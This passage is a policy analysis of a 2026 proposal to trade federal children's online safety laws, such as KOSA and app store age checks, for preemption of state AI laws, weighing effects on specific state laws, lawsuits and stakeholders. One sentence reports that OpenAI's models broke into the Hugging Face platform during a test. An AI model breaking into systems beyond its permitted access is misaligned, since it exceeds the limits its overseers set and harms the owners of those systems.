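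The White House also wanted to stop states from unduly burdening people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it. Michael Kratsios, who later attended the June meeting, suggested in an interview that this would cover state laws "banning particular verticals", apparently meaning whole types of AI service. He was reacting to a New York bill about chatbots that give professional advice, but a state ban on companion chatbots for minors could also fit that description.

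The terms that attendees reported in June would therefore not necessarily have broken the March promise as far as chatbots were concerned. Displacing state social media laws, however, would have gone well beyond what the White House had publicly asked for. The March document's three targets for preemption all concerned AI, and a state law that requires parental consent for an Instagram account isn't an AI law in any ordinary sense. As late as June 14, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported the White House's assurance that it wouldn't target state laws protecting children.

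### Five state laws

The table below shows how each kind of preemption would affect five state laws. It assumes that the package contained Lee's app store bill and the Senate's KOSA, but not the SCREEN Act or the GUARD Act. It also assumes that one clause governed the whole package, and that courts read "subject matter" as they did in *Easterwood*.

| State law | Subject-matter preemption | Conflict preemption | Federal floor |
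|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: age checks in app stores | Falls | Mostly survives | Survives |
| California: age signal from the operating system | Probably falls for phones and tablets | Survives unless its signal contradicts the store's | Survives unless its signal contradicts the store's |
| Texas: age checks on pornography sites | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Tennessee: age checks and parental consent on social media | Uncertain | Probably survives | Survives |
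| California: companion chatbots | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |

The Texas app store law covers almost exactly what Lee's bill covers, so any subject-matter clause would displace it, but parents in Texas wouldn't lose much. Families in Utah and Alabama could lose more, because their states have ordered stores to check existing accounts as well as new ones, while Lee's text covers only new accounts. Under conflict preemption, Apple could obey both Texas and federal law by following the stricter rule on each point. It might still argue, relying on *Geier*, that Congress wanted a single national system.

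**California's device law** accepts a self-declared age, while Lee's bill would make developers use one that the store had verified. If a teenager's phone reported that he was an adult but the store had verified him as 15, a court would probably tell the developer to follow the federal law and use the store's age. A floor wouldn't protect California's rule, because it protects state laws that are stricter than the federal law, and this one is less strict. The California law also covers computers, which Lee's bill mostly doesn't, so that part is more likely to survive under every kind of preemption.

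**The Texas pornography law** is safe in this version of the package because neither federal bill requires pornography sites to check ages. Family groups wanted to add the SCREEN Act, which would have put the Texas law at risk. Under subject-matter preemption, a federal age check requirement for pornography sites would displace the state one, including its penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Adding the act would have extended age checks to states without such a law, but it might have replaced stricter rules in states that have one.

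**Tennessee's social media law**, from Blackburn's own state, is the hardest case. KOSA regulates social media but doesn't require age verification, and it requires a parent's consent only for children under 13. Tennessee could therefore argue that KOSA doesn't subsume its law, at least for teenagers, much as the federal rules in *Easterwood* didn't settle what warnings the crossing needed. A platform would reply that the subject is children's safety on social media, which KOSA covers, and that Lee's bill already requires a parent's consent to download the app. Tennessee has the better argument if courts define the subject narrowly, partly because a teenager can open an account in a browser without downloading anything.

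A platform might also make the *Geier* argument under conflict preemption. KOSA disclaims any duty to verify ages, so the platform could say Congress meant to let it choose between checking ages and making its service safer for everyone. But the disclaimer limits only what KOSA itself requires. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a similar federal decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats as a ban on state claims. If the federal law set a floor, that would largely settle the question in Tennessee's favor.

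**California's chatbot law** would probably survive because neither federal bill sets rules for stand-alone chatbots. A "related to" clause would put it in slightly more danger, because some of its duties depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor, and the federal age signal would supply that knowledge. That connection seems too remote to displace the whole law, but a company facing many lawsuits would have reason to try the argument.

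The last two rows of the table would change under the wider terms that attendees reported. Tennessee's law would be preempted. California's SB 243 might be too, depending on what the officials meant by state GUARD Acts. If they meant only laws that bar minors from companion chatbots, SB 243 would remain in force because it doesn't bar them. If they meant any state law on children and chatbots, SB 243 would be preempted, and Maya, the 14-year-old with the companion app, would lose her break reminders and get no federal protection in their place.

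### Attorneys general and private lawsuits

A federal law that replaces state law can still let state attorneys general enforce the new rules. Lee's bill, the GUARD Act, the Senate's KOSA and the KIDS Act would all let them sue under at least some of the new federal rules. The GUARD Act would let them seek only court orders, while Lee's bill and the KIDS Act would also let them recover damages for residents.

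Under those two bills, a state attorney general would normally have to notify the FTC before suing, and the FTC could join the case. If the FTC had already sued a company, no state could sue it for the same violation until that case ended. A slow federal case against Apple could therefore keep every state from suing over the same violation for years.

Lee's clause could block state suits under general consumer protection laws because it has no exception for them. *Morales* was itself a dispute over attorneys general using such laws. If a store falsely advertised its children's section as safe, it might argue that any state suit over the claim was "related to" the federal bill. Congress could prevent this by expressly preserving general consumer protection laws, as the March version of the SCREEN Act did.

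Preemption would restrict private lawsuits most where a state has given parents a special right to sue. Utah enforces its app store law only through private suits, and Lee's bill would displace that law without giving parents a federal right to sue. A Utah parent might argue that her claim counts as "tort law", which the bill preserves, but the claim would depend on the state duty that the bill displaces. Users in California would lose their right to at least $1,000 per violation if the package displaced SB 243.

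Ordinary negligence and product design suits are in a stronger position because Lee's bill preserves contract and tort law and the KIDS Act also expressly preserves product liability law. Senator Blumenthal still objected, telling reporters in June that preemption "should not be a part of it, period", according to Axios, although his own bill, KOSA, has included language to displace conflicting state laws since at least 2025.

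Thayer argued that preemption broad enough to displace much of the current litigation would be justified only if Congress also passed the SCREEN Act and the GUARD Act. He said the GUARD Act would give people a right to sue chatbot companies, but neither Senate version of the bill does. Passing both acts would therefore still leave injured families without a new federal claim to replace the state claims they lost.

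### If a court struck down the federal rule

If Congress passed Lee's bill and it preempted the Texas and Utah laws, those laws might not come back into force even if a court later held that the federal age checks violated the First Amendment.

Lee's bill has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of an act in force if a court strikes down one part. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause in place, states would still be unable to pass laws "related to" those duties, so app stores would have neither a federal rule nor a state one to follow.

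A state would have two decent answers. It could argue that Congress would never have wanted the preemption without the protections, so the clause should fall as well. It could also cite *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting. There, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply order states not to legislate and that, to preempt state law, it has to regulate private parties or give them rights. The stores would reply that the clause gives them a right to operate free of state age-check rules, and that the Court in *Murphy* explained the airline law the same way. The outcome is hard to predict, and the litigation could take years.

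The gap could open even sooner if a judge temporarily blocked the federal duties. A preliminary injunction stops the government from enforcing a rule but leaves it in the statute, so the stores would argue that the preemption clause still applied during the appeal. In Texas, Judge Pitman's block on the app store law lasted five months. In 1998, Congress passed the online pornography law that the Supreme Court later considered in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. Courts blocked that law before it took effect, and the litigation ended in 2009 without the government ever having enforced it.

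Courts are more likely to strike down the federal rule for some services than for others. Sieff and colleagues, whose firm represents challengers to these laws, wrote in January 2026 that restrictions on access to fully protected speech had "consistently failed" in court. The Fifth Circuit has since let Texas enforce its app store law, which improves the prospects for a federal version.

The First Amendment also binds the states, which reduces the practical loss from preemption. If a court struck down Lee's bill for burdening too much speech, the Texas law would probably fail for the same reason, so Texas would have lost little through preemption. Losing state laws that are legally safer than the federal one would be more serious. California's device law, which requires no proof of age, might survive a challenge even if Lee's bill didn't, and so might a state rule requiring chatbots to identify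 themselves as AI. A broad preemption clause could remove both with nothing to replace them.

A federal floor mostly avoids this problem because stricter state laws stay in force. Congress could also keep broad preemption but add a sentence suspending it whenever a court blocks the federal duties. Lee's text has no such provision.

### One national rule or many state rules

The best argument for a national rule is practical. In June 2026 a 17-year-old needed a parent's consent to open a social media account in Tennessee but not in Ohio, where the requirement stopped at 16. Florida barred children under 14 altogether. To obey all three states, a platform has to collect more data, because it must know where a teenager lives as well as her age. A family that moves may have to repeat the process. The argument is stronger for app stores, because Apple and Google each run one national system and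 could apply one set of age bands to everyone.

A national rule would also protect children in states that have passed nothing, and teenagers elsewhere could no longer get around their own state's law by using a VPN to appear to be in one of those states. But a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter laws, would bring most of those benefits too. Congress would need to displace those stricter laws only if it wanted the rules to be uniform.

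Thayer adds that a patchwork of state laws could slow American AI companies in their competition with China. That may be true of laws on how companies build and test their models. The argument is less persuasive for age checks, since a company can train the same model whether or not Tennessee requires parental permission for teenage users. Age checks mainly add costs to the consumer product, and those costs would burden small companies most.

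Defenders of state regulation point out that the states have acted while Congress has not. By Thayer's count, legislators in 27 states introduced hundreds of online child safety bills in the first half of 2026. State legislatures can also revise a law within a year or two when the technology changes, whereas Congress last passed a major children's privacy law in 1998.

Forty state attorneys general made a related argument in a letter to Congress criticizing the House version of KOSA, according to Mondaq's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. They asked the House to preserve stronger state laws, as the Senate bill does. They also argued that requiring companies to have "reasonable policies" would change little, because many already have them and children are still getting hurt. If they are right, replacing stronger state laws with a weak federal rule would leave some children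 worse off than having no federal rule.

Differences between state laws also help researchers study the laws' effects. David Lang and his colleagues could measure how people evaded age checks on pornography sites only because some states required the checks and others didn't. A single national rule would make that kind of comparison much harder. But teenagers in a state with a bad law have to live under it, and courts have blocked many state age-check laws after companies and states spent years litigating them.

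Cochrane told Mitchell that Congress should displace state law only as far as its own protections reach. Otherwise, he said, "you're going to preempt far more than what you protect". Lee's bill comes fairly close to meeting that standard for app stores, where it would replace most state rules with a similar federal one, though its "related to" clause is broader than it needs to be. The wider terms reported from the White House meeting would not meet it, because they would have displaced state chatbot and social media laws in exchange for an age check at the app store.

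## Who backed the bargain, who opposed it and what became of it

Cochrane was one of several advocates who wouldn't endorse Blackburn's package until they had read its preemption clause. "What's going to make or break the deal is the language of preemption," he told Mitchell in June. Most of the groups involved wanted something in the package, but few could tell what they would lose without seeing the clause.

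### The White House and Blackburn

The White House stood to end a year of failed attempts to override state AI laws, and it also had an election to consider. A conservative leader with doubts about preemption told Mitchell that without a children's safety law, Republicans would let Democrats present themselves as the pro-family party in the midterms.

The broader the preemption, the more the administration stood to gain. Under the narrow version that Blackburn's office described, states would have kept most of their AI laws, and the White House would have backed a duty of care that much of the technology industry disliked while getting little of what it wanted in return. This may be why factions within the White House were divided over how broad the preemption should be, as Axios reported on June 24.

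Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan thought a legislative victory would help her campaign. An endorsement from President Trump would also help, and he had declined to choose between the two members of Congress seeking the Republican nomination. But she had blocked the 2025 moratorium in the name of protecting children. If the clause was broad, she could have lost her reputation for protecting them, and Tennessee could have lost its own social media law.

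### Meta, Apple and Google

Meta helped derail KOSA in 2024 and opposed it again in 2025. It dropped its opposition on June 16, 2026, according to *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026), a statement from the digital rights group Fight for the Future. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) later said the reversal was reportedly part of a deal that would have preempted state AI regulation and required Apple and Google to verify ages.

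Meta also wanted protection from lawsuits. It had proposed making online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for claims about the safety or privacy of minors online, according to *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Insurance Journal. A source told Reuters that Meta had offered to drop its opposition to KOSA in exchange. Thousands of young users and their families were suing Meta, and the first trial had ended in a combined $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube.

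A Meta spokesperson said the provision would not end existing lawsuits. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, said it would end every suit still pending when the law took effect. The wording Reuters published supports Duncan's reading, since it covers "all claims" and makes no exception for pending ones, although another clause could have added one. Blackburn's office said it had not seen the language and "would never consider it". Meta had already announced its change of position by then, so it either valued the rest of the package enough to make that change or still hoped to win immunity later.

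The package would have affected the large companies quite differently. These entries are inferences from the bills and assume that preemption reached beyond children's safety:

| Company | Senate's KOSA | App store age checks | Preemption of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Duty of care for Instagram and Facebook | Apple and Google would do the first check | Fewer state rules for its AI products |
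| Google | Duty of care for YouTube | Would have to check ages in its store | Fewer state rules for Gemini |
| Apple | Limited exposure, mostly through messaging and video | Would have to check ages in its store | A smaller benefit |
| OpenAI | Probably doesn't cover ChatGPT | Would receive age signals for its apps | The main benefit |

Apple, Microsoft, X, Snap and Pinterest already supported KOSA, according to Fight for the Future. The package would therefore have paired a bill Apple endorsed with one it was fighting in Texas. Google had the most to lose, because it runs both an app store and a large video platform. None of the technology companies reported to have attended the June 8 meeting would comment to Politico.

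The AI companies would have given up very little in exchange for preemption under the package as reported. They would have had to give up more if advocates had succeeded in adding the GUARD Act.

The White House also helped Meta with a planned Senate hearing on child safety, according to a Politico report quoted in *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* on The Nexus of Privacy, a critic's blog. Politico's anonymous sources said that Meta representatives met White House staff about the hearing in late May and early June, and that the White House then agreed to support a bill of Senator Grassley's if he let less prominent executives testify in place of the heads of Meta and Google.

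### Family groups and bereaved parents

According to Mitchell's sources, conservative family groups wanted almost everything in the package, and most trusted Blackburn to protect children. They were less sure of the White House. Meta's support made some of them more suspicious. An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that if Meta could accept the bill, it might be "a KOSA that I wouldn't want".

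A mother whose child had died by suicide called it "devastating" that the White House hadn't included bereaved parents in its discussions. She wanted a strong federal law that would not "strap the hands of the states".

Parents had more influence in the House, where they were pivotal in the talks that removed broad preemption from the KIDS Act, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. That compromise, announced on June 22, weakened the White House's case by showing that a children's safety bill could attract Democrats without broad preemption. But the House bill had no duty of care or app store checks, so groups that wanted those still had a reason to deal with Blackburn.

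### Opponents of age checks

Civil liberties groups disliked both halves of the bargain because they expected the federal bills to make people identify themselves online and wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI. Evan Greer, who directs Fight for the Future, argued that technology giants support bills like KOSA because the bills leave their business model untouched. That explanation fits Meta's reversal in June fairly well, but it is weaker for Apple, Microsoft and Snap, which had endorsed KOSA by 2025, before anyone offered them preemption in return.

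Free-market groups were more torn, because many wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, called the state rules onerous but still urged the administration to "walk away". In his view, the package would trade free expression for a "narrow, still undefined" preemption clause. Like Apple and Google, he objected to requiring age checks for harmless apps. He thought parents could rely on the controls that Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI already offer.

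Loesel also argued that Congress should consider each bill on its own merits. The principle is reasonable, but the Senate had already considered AI preemption more or less on its merits in 2025 and rejected it almost unanimously. Without something to trade, the administration had no obvious way to reach 60 votes. Loesel's better argument is that the offer conceded too much, particularly if Blackburn's narrow wording prevailed.

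The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, preferred to get uniform rules through a comprehensive federal privacy law with a single national standard instead. It asked for one in *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), an August 5 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### What the polling can support

Supporters of the package often cited public opinion. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, 83% of Americans favored age verification in app stores and 81% favored it for pornography sites. The American Principles Project, which was lobbying for both requirements, commissioned the poll. Mitchell reported the results without the sample size or question wording.

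People who favor keeping children off pornography sites may feel differently about showing their own license to download a weather app, and a pollster can ask about one without mentioning the other. The poll results are decent evidence that the general idea of age verification is popular, but they don't show that voters would accept a particular method or give up state AI laws in exchange.

The numbers may also have had little effect on Congress, where the app store bill had cleared its House committee by only three votes in March.

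### No bill from Blackburn

Mitchell's sources expected the president to comment on the package in the week of June 15. He had taken no public position by June 17, and searches found no later endorsement from him.

A month later, Blackburn still had not introduced a bill. On July 21 Senator Cruz, whose committee would have considered it, said that if she introduced her children's bill with narrow AI preemption, "it's my intention to mark it up", meaning to have the committee amend and vote on it. He expected to support it. The insurance trade group NAMIC (2026) called this a change from his earlier stance. According to a forum post, *Senate Commerce will markup Blackburn's package of AI and kids safety bills*, which relayed reporting by Punchbowl News, he had also said that he didn't think the package had the votes.

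Cruz was an awkward partner for her. Relations between the two had been cold since she abandoned the 2025 moratorium, according to Zweifel-Keegan. By late June Cruz was reportedly working on his own combination of children's safety bills and AI preemption, as The Nexus of Privacy noted.

Searches found no record that Blackburn introduced the package. *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda for August 5, lists five bills, but neither the package nor the App Store Accountability Act, the most likely source of the age verification requirement, is among them. KOSA was on the agenda as a standalone bill, and the committee approved it without the AI preemption that the White House had wanted in exchange.

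Cruz had also planned a committee session on AI before the August recess. He canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan. Legis1, a legislative news service, reported that the committee put off broader AI legislation until after the summer.

These decisions separated the two halves of the bargain. Blackburn no longer needed a deal with the White House to get KOSA through committee, though she might still have wanted its help with House Republican leaders, who opposed the duty of care. The administration had lost the bill most likely to carry preemption through the Senate.

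### The Meta settlement

On August 26, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harmed children. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and introduce age verification. Meta would also limit users under 18 to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifted the restrictions. The settlement still needed court approval at the end of August.

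Meta thus accepted an age verification duty of its own, although the June package would have placed that duty on Apple and Google. A Meta official told reporters that legislation would have been better because it could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules". The official said of KOSA, "We didn't get there this Congress". By then, Axios was writing that the June deal "would have" preempted state laws.

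The settlement terms also reflect Meta's concern about competitors. The limits on minors would tighten, and Meta would pay about $5.3 billion of the total, only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopted similar restrictions and paid the states a matching sum.

Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, was less generous about Meta's change of position, saying the company would accept a duty of care "if they get their pound of flesh in return". The immunity proposal from June supports his account. The settlement left private lawsuits and other cases against the company in place, so Meta still had a reason to seek protection from Congress.

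Supporters of new laws in Congress saw the Meta settlement as a "roadmap to what's possible", according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026). In a Senate Commerce Committee statement, Cruz and Schatz argued that the settlement didn't cover every company or every state, and promoted their Kids Off Social Media Act. They didn't mention KOSA or the June package.

### A different trade in September

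Over the summer, much of the debate shifted to the dangers of the most advanced AI models. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. That month members of Congress introduced several bills on the security of such models (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

By September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats. Stan, summarizing a Reuters report of September 11, described its main terms:

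- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

None of these terms involves checking a user's age. The senators had not published a text, so a later draft could have included an age check, but there was no report of one. Preemption was still the goal, but in exchange the administration's allies in the Senate were now discussing safety rules for AI developers instead of rules to protect children online.

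A bill about catastrophic risk with broad preemption could have been worse for family groups than the June package, because it might have displaced state chatbot laws without any federal protection for children in return. But the negotiators may have meant to override only state laws on advanced models.

Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* on September 16 that Congress had essentially run out of time to act on AI before the midterms. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced models on September 29.

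### Houchin's under-16 proposals

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, proposed the most ambitious age limit still under discussion that autumn. One of her bills would originally have barred children under 16 from social media. In early September the House Energy and Commerce Committee replaced the ban with a requirement that platforms get a parent's consent before processing the data of users under 16.

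Later that month she introduced another bill, cosponsored by Auchincloss, that would ban accounts for under-16s and make platforms delete existing accounts and their data. She told reporters on October 9 that she hoped to get an age minimum into "whatever the final bill package is", according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). She knew of no negotiations on the subject during the recess, though House committee staff had met their Senate counterparts on various issues.

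A ban on accounts would put more pressure on platforms to check ages than KOSA does, because they couldn't comply by making the service safer for everyone. Australia's experience suggests a ban would also be hard to enforce. A study in the British Medical Journal, quoted by The Nexus of Privacy, found that more than 85% of Australians under 16 "continued to use restricted social media platforms". The government's count of removed accounts doesn't measure this continued use.

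Houchin also cosponsored Auchincloss's bill on app store age signals, which offered another way to establish ages. A House subcommittee approved it in December 2025, but House leaders left it out of the KIDS Act. Passing the two bills together would have come closer to the June package's approach to age checks than anything else under discussion in October, though without the package's AI preemption.

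### After the November elections

In August, some advocates hoped that the session after the elections would improve KOSA's chances. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that opposes the bill, told The Record that a strong Democratic result could change the political calculation. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after being bullied online, had worked on the bill for four years and said her side had "never been in this good a position". But in October the House and Senate still disagreed over the duty of care, and members of each chamber called it a red line.

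When Congress returned, attention turned to lawsuits over child exploitation. A November 17 package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill included a measure by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The measure would let more victims of abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, according to Mollenkamp. She did not mention an age check in the measure or any revival of the June bargain.

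Durbin and Grassley had started trying to attach their proposal to the defense bill in June, while Blackburn was still negotiating with the White House. Axios warned at the time that their effort could complicate hers. Their effort had a clear advantage because Congress passes a defense bill every year and their proposal didn't require settling the dispute over state AI laws.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved twelve bills on November 18 while its Democrats boycotted the session, according to its news page. It is unclear whether any of the bills concerned age checks. Searches of news from November and early December found no further report of Blackburn's package.

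Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
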